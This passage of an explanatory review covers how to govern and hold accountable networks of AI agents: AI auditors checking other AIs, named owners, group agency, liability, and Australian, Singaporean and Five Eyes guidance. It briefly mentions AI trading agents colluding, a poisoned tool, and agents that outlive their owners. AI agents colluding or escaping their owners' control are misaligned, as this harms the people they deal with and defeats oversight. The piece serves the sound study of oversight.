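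*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes a fuller case for governing agents through networks. Developers mostly align models by training them on human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They argue that this can't scale to billions of agents and that agents need institutions instead. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. They propose that AI systems check each other through similarly defined roles, with humans filling some of them. For example, a labour department's AI could test a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could review an algorithm that the executive branch uses. Without such systems, they argue, a financial regulator would have to rely on graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between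 AI-assisted trading platforms.

The regulator example is persuasive, but the comparison with a court arguably supports Neely. Judges are replaceable, yet each case has a particular judge, and the parties can object if she owns shares in one of the companies involved. They couldn't do that if only the role mattered. An AI auditor's owner and model would likewise need to be known, so that people could check whether it shares interests or blind spots with the agents it audits.

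Neely's proposal works less well when the harm has no single cause. Reid and colleagues describe an energy market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and many customers' agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next seller, and the cycle repeats. Every agent has an owner and does what its owner wants, so a list of owners wouldn't identify a culprit. The marketplace's operator could answer for failing to slow the switching, but on the open web there might be no such operator.

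The two proposals are compatible. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent and the business process it carries out, and they also want shared institutions for failures that no single owner can prevent. Named owners couldn't have halted the poisoned tool without such institutions, which in turn need named owners so that someone can be held liable for harm.

### Can the group itself be responsible?

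If no individual owner is to blame, perhaps the group of agents is. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) is a conversation about this with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory of *group agency*. List gives three conditions for any agent, including a group. It must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on those surroundings to pursue its goals. A company can meet all three, but a crowd moving through a public square doesn't.

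A purchasing team with a common stock list, a shared budget target and a company card arguably qualifies. The buyer's and supplier's agents in the server deal probably don't, because each has its own goal and they share little beyond the deal. The energy customers' agents look even more like a crowd. List's theory therefore helps least with harms that emerge from many unconnected agents, where it is hardest to find anyone else to blame.

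List compares the problem to *responsibility gaps* in companies, where an organisation causes harm but nobody can trace it to a particular person. The law partly closes these gaps by making the company itself liable, so a court can order it to pay compensation even if no employee, manager or board member is individually liable. Some countries also hold companies criminally responsible. List sees this as a template for AI but doesn't claim that all of it carries over. A court can take a company's assets, but he leaves open what the equivalent would be for a group of AI agents.

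A group of agents could pay for harm only if someone had funded it beforehand, for example through a deposit or insurance. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI. Such a company could own assets and lose them, but it could also shield the people behind it. If it has $1,000 and causes $100,000 of damage, its victims recover at most 1 per cent unless the law also requires insurance or lets them sue the owners. It is therefore safest to hold the group liable in addition to the owners, not instead of them.

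### What governments have asked for so far

The Australian framework creates no duties. The government's summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), describes it as a map of the risks, the available controls and who could act on each. Reid and colleagues recommend no policies and prescribe no particular controls, because a control that makes sense for a bank's payments may be excessive for booking meeting rooms. Their report also states that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

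For individual agents, Reid and colleagues refer companies to official guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues cite it when they advise companies to give agents their own identities and permissions, not an employee's login. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in 2026 with partners from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Some rules come instead from private standards such as AIUC-1, which requires a log of the whole chain of agents' actions.

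The law is less settled. Reid and colleagues note that many regulations rest on general principles, and nobody has yet fully worked out how these apply to agents. A company that sends agents into a marketplace is still bound by its existing obligations, such as contracts and customers' conditions on the use of their data, and should check them before any data leaves its systems. If an agent causes harm, legal responsibility depends on finding a principal who owed a duty and whom the victim can pursue. There is no such principal when an agent has outlived its owner or never had one, and Reid and colleagues leave it to lawmakers to decide whether such an agent should have its own legal status.
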